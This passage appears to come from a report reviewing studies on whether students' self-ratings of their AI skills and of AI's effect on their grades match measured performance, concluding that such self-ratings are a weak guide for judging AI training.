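In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), students rated their ability to use AI for learning at 3.7 out of 5 on average, but these ratings were not significantly correlated with their scores on a prompt-writing test (−0.15). The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 22 students, too few to rule out a modest link between confidence and ability.

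People can sometimes judge the effect of AI fairly well. Contractor and Reyes asked their students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who had been allowed to use AI gave estimates close to the measured gain, while those who had gone without it overestimated. Experience with the tool may have helped the first group, but they had also just taken two tests without AI, which gave them feedback that most people who use a chatbot at work or for homework never get.

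Students also tend to say AI helps them more with assignments than with exams. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 74.7 percent said AI had improved their assignment grades and 61.4 percent said it had improved their exam grades. One would expect this gap if AI improves the finished work more than the student's knowledge. But one student who saw little benefit in exams attributed this partly to rules against using AI in them, and the survey did not measure actual grades.

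Self-ratings can also miss an improvement. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a workshop on using AI critically. Afterwards, students clearly managed their use of AI better during a science task, but their ratings of their own AI skills hardly changed. Those ratings did not predict how students behaved during the task or how well they did. An agency that judged its reviewer training by asking staff to rate themselves could drop a course that worked, or keep one that only made staff more confident.
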